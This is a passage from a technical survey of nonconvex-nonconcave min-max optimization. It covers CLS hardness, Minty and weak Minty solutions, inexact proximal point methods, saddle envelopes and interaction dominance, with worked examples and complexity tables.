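In all of these constructions, the number of variables grows with the size of the problem they encode. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Kalavasis, Patsilinakos and colleagues, October 2026) treats the smallest case, where x and y are each a single number between 0 and 1.

They prove that finding an approximate fixed point of GDA on this square is CLS-hard. CLS contains the problems that are in both PPAD and PLS, the class of local search problems in which every step improves some potential, so CLS-hardness is weaker than PPAD-hardness. Finding a fixed point of gradient descent is CLS-complete.

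In two dimensions, a grid search takes on the order of 1/ε² queries, so the problem is easy at moderate accuracy. The theorem concerns very high accuracy. Unless all CLS problems can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm can reach accuracy ε in time polynomial in log(1/ε), which is proportional to the number of digits of accuracy. Kalavasis and colleagues also prove that deterministic algorithms that can only query f and its gradient need at least on the order of 1/√ε queries.

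### When ρ is small compared with the accuracy

Weak monotonicity does suffice on its own if the domain is small enough. Let Z be the feasible set for both players, with diameter D, and let F be ρ-weakly monotone. Pick any point z₀ in Z and consider

G(z) = F(z) + ρ(z − z₀).

The added term makes the field monotone, so G comes from a convex-concave problem. Existing methods solve such problems to high accuracy with a number of queries polynomial in d and log(1/ε).

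The solution z\* is the result of a proximal step from z₀ with γ = 1/ρ. By the residual bound for proximal steps, z\* violates the stationarity condition for F by at most ρ|z\* − z₀| per unit of distance. Since |z\* − z₀| ≤ D, z\* is ρD-stationary for the original problem, so accuracy ε is achievable whenever ρD ≤ ε. If the domain is a box and z₀ is its centre, the distance is at most D/2 and the residual at most ε/2, which leaves ε/2 for the solver's error.

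In the quadratic example with ρ = 0.1, a = 1 and z₀ = (1, 1) on the square [−1, 1]², the equation G(z) = 0 has the solution (−0.1, 0.1), which lies inside the square. The residual there is 0.14, compared with 0.9 at z₀ and the general bound ρD = 0.28. Repeated proximal steps converge in this example, but in general they can cycle unless f satisfies a further condition, such as having a Minty solution.

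The condition ρD ≤ ε is restrictive. The cube with d = 100 has a diameter of about 14, so an accuracy of ε = 0.01 requires ρ to be at most 0.0007. Under this condition, the wrong-signed curvature can change a slope in the wrong direction by at most ε across the whole domain, so f is convex-concave up to the required accuracy.

A fixed ρ, however small, does not make stationary points easy to find at every accuracy ε. Multiplying a hard 1-smooth function from the query lower bound by ρ gives a ρ-weakly convex-weakly concave function, and finding a ρε-stationary point of it is as hard as finding an ε-stationary point of the original. A small ratio of ρ to L is not enough either. When ρ is below 1, adding a term uv to the scaled function, where u is a new variable for the minimiser and v one for the maximiser, raises L to 1 but leaves ρ unchanged and the problem just as hard.

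The answer depends on ρD/ε. Polynomially many queries are enough when this ratio is at most 1, but the worst case takes exponentially many when it exceeds some fixed power of d. The hardness papers don't treat ρ separately from L, and neither argument covers the values in between. The constant-accuracy case that Bernasconi and colleagues leave open in their query paper falls in this range. Their bound doesn't rule out a method that needs only about d^(1/ε) queries, which is polynomial in d for each fixed ε.

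## What does a Minty solution add, and how fast are the resulting methods?

Weak monotonicity guarantees that every proximal step with γ < 1/ρ has a unique solution, but not that the steps lead to a stationary point. Liu and colleagues get the second guarantee by assuming that the problem has a Minty solution.

Two inequalities that look almost the same matter here. A feasible point z\* satisfies the Stampacchia inequality if

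⟨F(z\*), z − z\*⟩ ≥ 0 for every feasible z,

and the Minty inequality if

⟨F(z), z − z\*⟩ ≥ 0 for every feasible z.

The Stampacchia inequality, which is the stationarity condition from the first section, involves the field only at z\*, while the Minty inequality involves it at every other point.

From a point z, the players move along −F(z), and the solution lies in the direction z\* − z. The inner product of these two directions is ⟨F(z), z − z\*⟩. A Minty solution is a point z\* for which this product is non-negative at every feasible z, so the angle between −F(z) and the direction to z\* never exceeds 90 degrees. For f = xy the angle is exactly 90 degrees everywhere, so the origin is a Minty solution even though GDA moves away from it.

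### When one inequality implies the other

If F is continuous and the feasible set is convex, every Minty solution is stationary. Arefizadeh and Nedić (2025), in *On Non-Monotone Variational Inequalities*, give a short proof. Take any feasible z and apply the Minty inequality at the point z\* + t(z − z\*), with t between 0 and 1. Dividing by t gives

⟨F(z\* + t(z − z\*)), z − z\*⟩ ≥ 0,

and letting t shrink to 0 turns this into the Stampacchia inequality.

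The converse holds if F is monotone, because

⟨F(z), z − z\*⟩ = ⟨F(z) − F(z\*), z − z\*⟩ + ⟨F(z\*), z − z\*⟩,

and neither term on the right is negative when z\* is stationary. Without monotonicity the converse can fail. Zhao, Zhu and Zhang (2025), in *New Classes of Non-monotone Variational Inequality Problems Solvable via Proximal Gradient*, use the field F(x) = −x on the interval from −1 to 1. The points −1, 0 and 1 are all stationary, but none is a Minty solution. Moving along −F leads right from any positive x and left from any negative x, so no single point attracts from both sides.

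The quadratic example has no Minty solution either. Its only unconstrained stationary point is the origin, which would be a Minty solution only if ⟨F(z), z⟩ ≥ 0 for all z. But ⟨F(z), z⟩ = −ρ|z|², which is negative for all z ≠ 0 when ρ > 0, whatever the value of a. The proximal method still converges on this example when the interaction is strong enough, so a Minty solution is sufficient for convergence but not necessary.

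A nonconvex-nonconcave function can still have a Minty solution. For f(x, y) = g(x) + xy − g(y) with g(x) = x²/2 − 2cos x, an earlier calculation showed that ⟨F(z), z⟩ ≥ 0.56|z|², so the origin is a Minty solution.

### A Minty solution is a saddle point

The assumption demands more than it may seem to. Suppose X and Y are separate convex sets, f is differentiable and (x\*, y\*) is a Minty solution. Apply the inequality at points where y = y\*. The y-terms vanish, leaving

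⟨∇ₓf(x, y\*), x − x\*⟩ ≥ 0 for every x in X.

The function f(·, y\*) therefore never decreases along any straight line leading away from x\*, so x\* is a global minimiser. Similarly, y\* is a global maximiser of f(x\*, ·), so (x\*, y\*) is a saddle point.

Assuming that a Minty solution exists therefore means assuming that the minimax problem has a global saddle point. The function (x − y)² on the unit square has no saddle point, so it has no Minty solution. A problem can also have a saddle point but no Minty solution. The function x⁴/4 − x²/2 − y²/2 has saddle points at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), but neither is a Minty solution, because gradient steps from x = −0.5 lead away from the first and those from x = 0.5 lead away from the second.

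The methods below find a stationary point, which need not be the Minty solution. For example, suppose a single player minimises x⁴/4 − 2x³/3 + x²/2, whose derivative is x(x − 1)². The point 0 is a Minty solution and the global minimum. The derivative is also zero at x = 1, which is not a local minimum, and gradient descent with small steps from x = 1.5 converges to 1 rather than 0.

### The inexact proximal point method

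Liu and colleagues make three assumptions:

- the feasible set is convex and no two of its points are further apart than D;
- F is ρ-weakly monotone;
- a Minty solution z\* exists.

Their method repeats the proximal step with γ = 1/(2ρ), but solves each step only approximately.

1. Choose a feasible starting point z₀.
2. In round k, form the field of the penalised problem, Fₖ(z) = F(z) + 2ρ(z − zₖ).
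3. Run an inner method from zₖ until it reaches a point zₖ₊₁ with ⟨Fₖ(zₖ₊₁), zₖ₊₁ − z⟩ ≤ c/(k + 1) for every feasible z, where c is a constant. If the inner method is random, this has to hold on average.
4. After K rounds, return one of z₀, …, z_(K−1) at random, choosing zₖ with probability proportional to (k + 1)^α for some α ≥ 1.

The inner method must be more accurate as k grows, so later rounds take more computation. The output is drawn at random from the rounds because the proof bounds the average error over them, not the error of the last one.

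### Where the proof uses each assumption

Let z̄ₖ be the exact solution of the k-th subproblem, which is the proximal point of zₖ. The aim is to show that |zₖ − z̄ₖ| becomes small, because the stationarity condition at z̄ₖ fails by at most |zₖ − z̄ₖ|/γ per unit of distance.

Weak monotonicity comes first. With γ = 1/(2ρ), the field Fₖ is ρ-strongly monotone, so the accuracy condition on the inner method limits its distance from the exact solution:

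ρ|zₖ₊₁ − z̄ₖ|² ≤ c/(k + 1).

Next comes the Minty solution. By the definition of Fₖ, F(zₖ₊₁) = Fₖ(zₖ₊₁) + 2ρ(zₖ − zₖ₊₁). The Minty inequality at zₖ₊₁ and the accuracy condition with z = z\* together give

⟨zₖ − zₖ₊₁, zₖ₊₁ − z\*⟩ ≥ −c/(2ρ(k + 1)).

Substituting this into the expansion of |zₖ − z\*|² gives

|zₖ₊₁ − z\*|² ≤ |zₖ − z\*|² − |zₖ − zₖ₊₁|² + c/(ρ(k + 1)).

The last term is the error from solving the subproblem inexactly. Apart from that error, each round brings the iterate closer to z\* by an amount that depends on how far it moved. Without the Minty inequality, a long step could lead away from z\*.

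Since zₖ₊₁ is close to z̄ₖ, the distance moved can't be much smaller than |zₖ − z̄ₖ|. More precisely, |zₖ − zₖ₊₁|² ≥ ½|zₖ − z̄ₖ|² − |zₖ₊₁ − z̄ₖ|². Combining the three inequalities gives

½|zₖ − z̄ₖ|² ≤ |zₖ − z\*|² − |zₖ₊₁ − z\*|² + 2c/(ρ(k + 1)).

The last step multiplies each inequality by its weight (k + 1)^α and adds them. The weights increase, so the distances to z\* don't cancel completely, and the bounded domain limits what remains to K^α·D². Dividing by the sum of the weights yields Theorem 7 of the paper:

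average of |z_τ − z̄_τ|² ≤ 2(α + 1)D²/K + 4(α + 1)c/(ρK),

where τ is the randomly chosen round.

The increasing weights remove a logarithm, since with equal weights the errors c/(k + 1) would add up to about c·log K. However, equal weights would let the distances cancel down to |z₀ − z\*|², and this step wouldn't need a bounded domain.

The proof applies the Minty inequality only at the points z₁, z₂, … that the method visits, so the method would work just as well if the inequality failed elsewhere.

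### How many steps the method takes

For an output that is nearly ε-stationary, |z_τ − z̄_τ| has to be at most γε = ε/(2ρ). If gradient steps solve the subproblems, Liu and colleagues choose the inner accuracy so that c = ρD²/2, and the theorem gives

K = 16ρ²D²(α + 1)/ε².

With ρ = 0.1, D = 1, α = 1 and ε = 0.01, this is 16 × 0.01 × 2/0.0001 = 3,200 rounds.

K depends on ρ, D and ε only through the ratio ρD/ε, which is 10 here. Bernasconi and colleagues proved that without a Minty solution, the worst case takes exponentially many queries once this ratio exceeds some power of the dimension. With a Minty solution, the number of rounds grows only with the square of the ratio and doesn't depend on the dimension.

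The total number of steps also depends on the inner method. With gradient steps, each subproblem takes about (L/ρ)² steps, up to a logarithmic factor, and there are about ρ²/ε² rounds, for a total of about L²/ε². Extragradient takes only about L/ρ steps per subproblem, which reduces the total to about Lρ/ε². If F has jumps, only a subgradient method is available. Round k then takes (k + 1)² steps, so K rounds take about K³/3. Since K is of order 1/ε², the total is of order 1/ε⁶.

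The table gives the totals for the same values, with L = 1 and, for subgradients, a bound of 1 on their root-mean-square size.

| Inner method | Requires Lipschitz F | Order of total | Rounds | Total inner steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stochastic subgradient | no | 1/ε⁶ | 40,000 | 2 × 10¹³ |
| Gradient | yes | L²/ε² | 3,200 | 26 million |
| Extragradient | yes | Lρ/ε² | 4,800 | 5.2 million |

The 40,000 rounds follow from Theorem 7. The constant printed in the paper's corollary would give 11,200 rounds, too few for the theorem's bound to reach the target. Each extragradient step evaluates the field twice, so extragradient's total is about 10 million evaluations.

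For an average of n losses, evaluating the full field once takes n gradients. Variance reduction computes the full field only occasionally and corrects it with single examples in between. Liu and colleagues show that this reduces the number of gradients needed from order nL²/ε² for gradient steps to order (nρ² + L²)/ε².

A smooth problem with a Minty solution doesn't need the outer loop, however. Consider plain extragradient without constraints, with trial point w̄ = w − ηF(w). The Minty inequality at w̄ and the Lipschitz condition give

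|w' − z\*|² ≤ |w − z\*|² − η²(1 − η²L²)|F(w)|².

Every step with η < 1/L therefore moves closer to z\* unless the field is already zero. With η = 1/(√2·L) and a start at distance D from z\*, one of the first 4L²D²/ε² iterates has a field of size at most ε. For the values above this is 40,000 steps, less than a hundredth of the 5.2 million in the table. By these bounds, the proximal method with extragradient inside is faster only if ρ is below roughly a thousandth of L. It has the advantage on objectives with kinks, where the extragradient argument fails because F isn't Lipschitz. For constrained problems, Arefizadeh and Nedić prove that extragradient iterates have a subsequence that converges to a solution whenever a Minty solution exists. They prove the same for Popov's method, which needs one fewer evaluation per step because it reuses the field from the previous trial point.

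### The synthetic experiment

Liu and colleagues first compare gradient steps and extragradient as inner methods on

f(x, y) = ½xᵀAx + xᵀy − ½yᵀAy, where A is diagonal with entries 1 and −ρ.

Both x and y are pairs of numbers with 0 ≤ x₂ ≤ x₁ ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ y₂ ≤ y₁ ≤ 1. The interaction cancels in the inner product with z, so at the origin

⟨F(z), z⟩ = x₁² − ρx₂² + y₁² − ρy₂² ≥ (1 − ρ)(x₁² + y₁²) ≥ 0.

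The origin is a Minty solution for every ρ below 1. This requires the constraints x₂ ≤ x₁ and y₂ ≤ y₁, because without them the point x = (0, 1), y = (0, 0) would give −ρ in the Minty inequality.

The paper states L = 1, but the Jacobian of F has norm √2 because its first pair of coordinates combines curvature 1 with interaction 1. The paper also gives D = √2, which is the diameter of X alone, while the diameter of the joint feasible set is 2. These errors don't invalidate the runs, because the step sizes computed from L = 1 are still small enough for both inner methods to converge.

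From the start x = y = (0.2, 0.1), these are the numbers of gradient evaluations until the gradient's size fell below 0.01:

| ρ | Gradient steps inside | Extragradient inside |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹ | 9,239 | 1,854 |
| 10⁻² | 500,334 | 10,942 |
| 10⁻³ | 14,857 | 62 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 144,579 | 60 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 1,441,992 | 60 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 14,416,139 | 60 |
| 10⁻⁷ | over 10⁸ | 60 |

Extragradient does better in every row, as the theory predicts. Both columns drop sharply between ρ = 10⁻² and ρ = 10⁻³, and the exact solution of the first subproblem, found by hand, explains the drop. Its gradient has size 0.0101 for ρ = 10⁻², just above the threshold, so the method needs a second round. For ρ = 10⁻³ the size is 0.001, and the run ends partway through the first subproblem.

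The rows from 10⁻³ down therefore show the effect of the step size and don't test the outer loop, because the wrong-signed curvature is too small to matter at an accuracy of 0.01. The theory prescribes a step size of about ρ/2 for gradient steps, so the number of gradient steps grows tenfold whenever ρ falls by a factor of ten, while the extragradient step size stays near 1/4.

In the version with 1,000 randomly weighted examples, the best inner method depends on the target gradient size. For ρ = 0.1, variance reduction reached a gradient of size 10⁻¹⁰ after 1,002 single-example gradients, while stochastic gradient steps took 12,710. For a target of 0.1, stochastic steps took 172 and variance reduction still took 1,002. Variance reduction begins with a full pass over the 1,000 examples, which is unnecessary when a rough answer is enough.

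### Image generation

Liu and colleagues also trained GANs on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and on LSUN's bedroom photographs. They used the Wasserstein GAN, whose discriminator gives each image a score instead of a probability, and a variant that penalises the discriminator's gradient. They solved the subproblems with stochastic gradient steps or with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. The baselines were the same optimisers without the proximal term, with either one or five discriminator updates per generator update.

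The measure was the inception score, which uses an image classifier and is higher when pictures are recognisable and varied. The proximal versions scored higher than the plain ones in all cases. Adam steps inside the proximal method raised the score faster than stochastic gradient steps did.

These results support the method more than the theory behind it. Some of the networks used ReLU activations, which can put downward kinks in the training loss and so violate both the smoothness and the weak convexity assumptions. Others used ELU, which is smooth and fits the assumptions better. The experiments also didn't test whether a Minty solution exists. The proximal versions had more settings to tune, including the number of inner steps and ρ (10⁻³ or 10⁻⁴). Their penalty, which keeps the weights near a recent point, could stabilise training for reasons unrelated to Minty solutions.

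### How strong the Minty assumption is

One objection is that these results depend mostly on the third assumption, that a Minty solution exists. The exponential lower bound applies to functions that are smooth and weakly convex-weakly concave on a bounded domain. These functions satisfy the first two assumptions, so only the third separates them from the tractable problems.

Liu and colleagues call the existence of a Minty solution their key assumption. They defend it by noting that most earlier work on non-monotone variational inequalities also assumes it, and that some weaker forms of monotonicity imply it. They add that analyses of how stochastic gradient descent trains neural networks use a similar assumption, which researchers have observed in experiments.

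The second defence concerns a single player minimising a loss. For a minimax problem, the assumption implies that a global saddle point exists, and evidence from minimisation doesn't show that GANs have one. Earlier work shows that the assumption is useful for proofs, but not that it holds for a given network.

Checking that a Minty solution exists is also hard. Verifying that a point is stationary takes one field evaluation and one linear optimisation over the feasible set, but the Minty inequality involves the field at every feasible point. Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Variational Inequalities under the Minty Condition* that deciding whether a Minty solution exists is coNP-complete, so no polynomial-time test exists unless P = NP. This holds even for two-player games in which each player's payoff is concave in that player's own strategy.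 If such a game is zero-sum, it is convex-concave and always has a Minty solution, so the hard instances are not zero-sum. The result therefore does not rule out an easier test specific to minimax problems.

There is, however, a simple kind of proof that no Minty solution exists. It consists of a probability distribution over feasible points z such that

the average of ⟨F(z), z' − z⟩ is positive for every feasible z'.

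If z\* were a Minty solution, setting z' = z\* would make every term in the average zero or negative, so the average could not be positive. For F(x) = −x on the interval from −1 to 1, choosing −1 and 1 with equal probability gives an average of ½(x' + 1) + ½(1 − x') = 1 for every x'. Anagnostides and colleagues show that a distribution with a positive average for every z' exists whenever there is no Minty solution.

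### High accuracy in polynomial time

A method that takes on the order of 1/ε² steps is acceptable for ε = 0.01 but not for ε = 10⁻¹⁰, where 1/ε² is 10²⁰. Anagnostides and colleagues give the first algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the dimension d and log(1/ε) for Lipschitz fields with a Minty solution. Earlier algorithms with such running times required stronger conditions, such as monotonicity.

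Their algorithm builds on the ellipsoid method, which keeps an ellipsoid that contains every Minty solution. In each round, the algorithm stops if the centre a is approximately stationary. Otherwise, the Minty inequality ⟨F(a), a − z\*⟩ ≥ 0 means that every Minty solution z\* lies on one side of a plane through a. The algorithm discards the half of the ellipsoid on the other side and encloses the remaining half in a smaller ellipsoid.

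This plan can fail when there is only one Minty solution. A single point has no volume, so the ellipsoid can shrink around it indefinitely without any centre being approximately stationary. Anagnostides and colleagues give a numerical example of the standard ellipsoid method failing this way.

The remedy is the trial step from extragradient. Without constraints, let ã = a − ηF(a) and apply the Minty inequality at ã instead. It gives

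⟨F(ã), a − z\*⟩ ≥ η⟨F(ã), F(a)⟩ ≥ η(1 − ηL)|F(a)|².

The new plane separates a from all the Minty solutions by a margin of order ε² if the field at a is larger than ε. The solutions therefore stay away from the edge of the ellipsoid, so its volume can't fall below a certain level. Since every round shrinks the volume by a fixed factor, the algorithm must soon find an approximately stationary centre. If it doesn't, the points ã it has visited supply a distribution that proves that no Minty solution exists. The algorithm can thus run without first checking that a Minty solution exists.

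The method returns a stationary point, which may not be a Minty solution. Finding an approximate Minty solution takes on the order of 1/ε evaluations even in one dimension and on the order of 2ᵈ in high dimensions. So although the assumption implies that a saddle point exists, no efficient general method is guaranteed to find it.

The algorithm is unsuited to large networks because an ellipsoid in d dimensions requires a d × d matrix, which has 10¹² entries for a million weights. It is more useful for small problems that demand high accuracy. Methods that use higher derivatives of F also reduce the number of iterations, but Anagnostides and colleagues note that the time per iteration grows exponentially with the order of the derivatives.

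### Faster stochastic methods

*Solving Nonconvex-Nonconcave Min-Max Problems exhibiting Weak Minty Solutions* (2022) improves the 1/ε⁶ rate for noisy gradients to order 1/ε⁴ when F is Lipschitz, using a method that reuses the previous gradient in place of extragradient's trial step. The result covers weak Minty solutions, which relax the Minty inequality by allowing a limited negative inner product. Each step averages gradients over on the order of 1/ε² examples, or about 10,000 for ε = 0.01. *Solving stochastic weak Minty variational inequalities without increasing batch size* (2023) removes the need for ever larger batches by adding a term that corrects the bias from the noise.

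The 2022 theorem assumes that F is Lipschitz, so it doesn't replace the rate of Liu and colleagues for objectives with kinks.

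## What if there is no Minty solution?

The quadratic example f(x, y) = −(ρ/2)x² + a·xy + (ρ/2)y² has no Minty solution, yet the proximal method converges on it when the interaction is strong enough. GDA never converges on it, because at any step size, every step moves the iterate further from the origin, the only stationary point.

By the earlier calculation, the proximal step multiplies the squared distance to the origin by 1/((1 − γρ)² + γ²a²). Expanding the square shows that this factor is below 1 exactly when

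γ > 2ρ/(ρ² + a²).

The method therefore diverges unless the step is long enough. Gorbunov, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *Convergence of Proximal Point and Extragradient-Based Methods Beyond Monotonicity*, remark that this is rare in optimisation, where shorter steps are normally safer. It happens because for tiny γ the method follows the continuous motion along −F, which spirals outwards as e^(ρt). The inward pull comes from the squared term γ²|F(w')|², which is negligible for short steps.

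The step also can't be too long, because weak convexity and weak concavity make the proximal subproblem well behaved only for γ < 1/ρ. Both conditions on γ can hold at once only if |a| > ρ.

For smaller a, damping helps. A damped proximal step goes only part of the way to the proximal point w':

new point = (1 − λ)w + λw', with λ between 0 and 1.

Let κ = ρ/(ρ² + a²). On the quadratic example, a damped step brings the iterate closer to the origin exactly when λ < 2(1 − κ/γ). Some λ therefore works whenever γ > κ, which is half the previous threshold. For every nonzero a, κ is below 1/ρ. The proximal point w' can be further from the origin than w even though the direction from w to w' points partly inwards, in which case a short step in that direction gets closer to the origin but a full step overshoots.

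In the table, ρ = 1. The last two columns give the factor by which one step with γ = 0.9 multiplies the distance to the origin.

| a | κ | γ that works undamped | γ that works damped | Factor, λ = 1 | Factor, λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 to 1 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| 1.2 | 0.41 | 0.82 to 1 | 0.41 to 1 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 0.5 | 0.8 | none | 0.8 to 1 | 2.17 | 0.97 |

For a = 1.2, an undamped step with γ = 0.5 multiplies the distance by 1.28, so whether the method converges depends on γ. For a = 0, the proximal step moves straight outwards and damping doesn't help.

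Here the method finds a stationary point that is not a saddle point. With y = 0, f equals −(ρ/2)x², so x = 0 is the minimiser's worst choice. A Minty solution is always a saddle point, so without the assumption that one exists, a saddle point is no longer guaranteed to exist.

### The saddle envelope

Grimmer and colleagues explain this behaviour with the saddle envelope f_γ, the value of the proximal subproblem as a function of its starting point. For γ < 1/ρ, the joint gradient field of f_γ at w is

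F_γ(w) = (w − w')/γ = F(w').

It follows that w − γF_γ(w) = w'. A proximal step on f is the same as a GDA step on f_γ with step size γ, and a damped step is a GDA step with step size λγ. GDA with a small step converges on any smooth function that is strongly convex in x and strongly concave in y. The damped method with small enough λ therefore converges whenever the envelope has these properties, even if f doesn't.

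For the quadratic example, the envelope is another quadratic of the same form. With ρ = 1, a = 3 and γ = 0.5,

f = −0.5x² + 3xy + 0.5y² and f_γ = 0.8x² + 1.2xy − 0.8y².

The function f is nonconvex in the minimising player's variable and nonconcave in the maximising player's, but its envelope is convex-concave. The Moreau envelope of a single-player function can't correct the curvature in this way.

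### Interaction dominance

The extra curvature comes from the opponent's reply. Suppose the minimiser moves from 0 to t while y starts at 0. The minimiser's own curvature lowers f by ρt²/2. The move also gives the maximiser a slope of at in y. The maximiser's best reply, after paying the proximal penalty, is y = at/(1/γ − ρ), which raises the value by a²t²/(2(1/γ − ρ)). The net change is (α/2)t², where

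α = a²/(1/γ − ρ) − ρ.

If α is positive, moving away from the origin leaves the minimiser worse off after the maximiser responds. The origin is therefore a solution in a limited sense, although either player would move away from it if the other's variable were fixed.

Grimmer and colleagues turn this calculation into a condition on general functions. With H_xx, H_xy, H_yx and H_yy for the blocks of the Hessian, f is α-interaction dominant in x if

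H_xx + H_xy(I/γ − H_yy)⁻¹H_yx is at least αI at every point,

and in y if

−H_yy + H_yx(I/γ + H_xx)⁻¹H_xy is at least αI at every point.

The second term in each line is never negative, so every ρ-weakly convex-weakly concave function satisfies both with α = −ρ. Strong interaction can raise α above zero. The envelope is convex-concave if α ≥ 0 in both variables, and strongly convex-strongly concave with modulus α/(1 + γα) if α > 0 in both.

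In that case f has exactly one stationary point, and the damped proximal method converges to it from every start at a linear rate, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step. For γ = 1/(2ρ) and λ = α/(α + 2ρ), each step multiplies the squared distance by at most

1 − (α/(α + 2ρ))².

With ρ = 1 and a = 3, α is 8 and λ is 0.8. The bound is 0.36, which equals the factor on the quadratic example.

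The threshold α = 0 can't be lowered. In the quadratic example, α > 0 is the same condition as γ > κ, and if it fails, the method diverges for every λ up to 1. The example also shows that the theorem fails without damping. With ρ = 1, a = 2 and γ = 1/3, α equals 1, and the method converges for λ below 0.8 but not for λ = 1. The theorem covers only λ up to 0.5 in this case, so its bound is somewhat conservative.

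A weaker result holds if f is interaction dominant in only one variable. If that variable is y, with α > 0, the envelope is strongly concave in y but may be nonconvex in x. A version of the method with a different amount of damping for each player then takes on the order of 1/ε² steps to reach a gradient of size ε, provided the y-iterates stay bounded.

### Strong, weak and moderate interaction

The polynomial example from Grimmer and colleagues, on which the proximal method converges locally, cycles or converges globally as A grows, is

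f(x, y) = h(x) + A·xy − h(y), where h(x) = (x + 3)(x + 1)(x − 1)(x − 3).

The second derivative of h is 12x² − 20, so f is 20-weakly convex-weakly concave for every A. The runs use the undamped step with γ = 1/40. At A = 1, the four attracting points lie near (±2, ±2). At A = 10, every run ends up on the same closed loop, and at A = 100 and A = 1,000, every run converges to the origin.

The quadratic example explains most of this. Near the origin, f is approximately −10x² + A·xy + 10y² plus a constant, which is the quadratic example with ρ = 20 and a = A. The undamped step with γ = 1/40 approaches the origin only if 40/(400 + A²) < 1/40, which requires A above about 35. At A = 10 the origin is the only stationary point, and it repels the iterates. Further out, the fourth-power terms, which are convex in x and concave in y, push the iterates back in, so they can neither converge nor diverge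 to infinity.

Interaction dominance gives a similar result on a larger region, the square where x and y lie between −4 and 4. There the condition holds with α = A²/212 − 20, which is positive for A above about 65. It can't hold on the whole plane, because the curvature in y grows with y, which makes the maximiser respond less to changes in x. A local version of the theorem covers starting points close enough to a stationary point when the condition holds in a ball around it.

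For weak interaction the guarantee is also local, but the argument is different. Without interaction, the problem would split into a minimisation over x and a maximisation over y, and the proximal method could solve each one locally. With weak interaction, the method starts from (x₀, y₀), where x₀ is a local minimiser of f(·, y') and y₀ is a local maximiser of f(x', ·) for any chosen reference point (x', y'). The x-gradient is zero at (x₀, y') and the y-gradient is zero at (x', y₀), so if the cross-derivatives have size at most δ, the gradient at (x₀, y₀) has size at most δ times the distance from (x', y'). Each player's curvature also stays close to its value at the corresponding point, provided that it changes slowly with the other variable. If the starting gradient and the change in curvature are both small enough, the damped method converges linearly to a nearby stationary point.

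Between these two regimes there is no such guarantee. A quantity that falls at every proximal step can't exist for all problems, since a run on a closed loop would have to lower it forever. The closest substitute that Grimmer and colleagues find is

V(x, y) = max over v of [f(x, v) − |v − y|²/(2γ)] − min over u of [f(u, y) + |u − x|²/(2γ)].

V measures how much the players could gain by moving alone under a penalty. It is never negative, because v = y and u = x already give zero, and for γ < 1/ρ it is zero only at stationary points. One proximal step satisfies

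V(w') ≤ V(w) − ½(α − ρ/(1 − γρ))|w − w'|².

The bound guarantees that V decreases only if α exceeds ρ/(1 − γρ). In the quadratic example, the bound holds with equality, and the condition reduces to γ > 2ρ/(ρ² + a²), the same threshold as for the undamped method. For smaller α, the bound limits how fast V can grow.

### Weak Minty solutions

Interaction dominance involves second derivatives at every point. A more economical assumption compares each point only with one solution, as the Minty condition does, but tolerates a limited violation. A stationary point z\* is a weak Minty solution with constant κ ≥ 0 if

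⟨F(z), z − z\*⟩ ≥ −κ|F(z)|² for every z.

With κ = 0 this is the Minty inequality. For constrained problems, the inequality must also hold when any outward normal vector of the feasible set is added to F(z). In the quadratic example, |F(z)|² = (ρ² + a²)|z|², so the origin is a weak Minty solution with κ = ρ/(ρ² + a²), the same number that limits the damped proximal step.

The step from the inequality to convergence is short. Let d = w − w' be the proximal displacement, so that F(w') = d/γ. The weak Minty inequality at w' gives ⟨d, w' − z\*⟩ ≥ −(κ/γ)|d|², and adding |d|² to both sides gives

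⟨d, w − z\*⟩ ≥ (1 − κ/γ)|d|².

Substituting this into the expansion of the squared distance after a damped step yields

|w − λd − z\*|² ≤ |w − z\*|² − λ(2(1 − κ/γ) − λ)|d|².

So if γ > κ and λ < 2(1 − κ/γ), every step moves closer to z\* unless w is already stationary. This is the same condition on λ as in the quadratic example, so that example is the worst case. The undamped method has λ = 1, so it needs γ > 2κ.

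A nonconvex-nonconcave problem may not have a weak Minty solution either. Zhao and colleagues give an example equivalent to f(x, y) = x²y with y ≤ 0. For the stationary point (0, 0), the inner product ⟨F(z), z⟩ is x²y, while |F(z)|² = x²(4y² + x²). When |x| is much smaller than |y|, the inner product is about −|F(z)|²/(4|y|). The factor 1/(4|y|) grows without bound as y approaches 0, so no κ is large enough. The other stationary points fail as well.

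### Negative comonotonicity

The version of this condition for pairs of points is negative comonotonicity, also known as cohypomonotonicity:

⟨F(z) − F(z'), z − z'⟩ ≥ −κ|F(z) − F(z')|² for all z and z'.

Setting z' to a stationary point shows that, under this condition, every stationary point is a weak Minty solution. Unlike weak monotonicity, the condition allows large violations of monotonicity where the field changes quickly and hardly any where it changes slowly.

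If F is L-Lipschitz, negative comonotonicity with constant κ implies weak monotonicity with modulus κL². The converse fails even when a single player minimises a function of one variable with a continuous second derivative. Negative comonotonicity rules out second derivatives strictly between −1/κ and 0, as Gorbunov and colleagues point out for the eigenvalues of a Hessian. A second derivative that is positive somewhere and negative elsewhere must pass through that interval, so the function's gradient is not negatively comonotone for any κ, although the function may be weakly convex. In a minimax problem, the interaction between the players can keep F changing quickly while the curvature passes through zero, so this argument need not apply.

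The saddle envelope links negative comonotonicity to interaction dominance. Let w and v be two points with proximal points w' and v'. Since w = w' + γF(w') and F_γ(w) = F(w'),

⟨F_γ(w) − F_γ(v), w − v⟩ = ⟨F(w') − F(v'), w' − v'⟩ + γ|F(w') − F(v')|².

The left-hand side is non-negative for all pairs exactly when F is negatively comonotone with κ = γ, and also exactly when the envelope is convex-concave, which is interaction dominance with α ≥ 0. The two conditions are therefore equivalent for a given γ < 1/ρ. Alacaoglu, Kim and Wright (2024) credit this equivalence to Hajizadeh and colleagues in *Revisiting Inexact Fixed-Point Iterations for Min-Max Problems*. So if κ < 1/ρ, the best constant κ is the smallest γ at which the envelope becomes convex-concave.

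This also shows how restrictive the condition is. The stationary points of a convex-concave function form a convex set, and f has the same stationary points as its envelope. A negatively comonotone field therefore can't have two isolated stationary points, so the polynomial example with A = 1, which has four attracting solutions, doesn't satisfy the condition. Gorbunov and colleagues conclude that the condition fails globally for many practical tasks.

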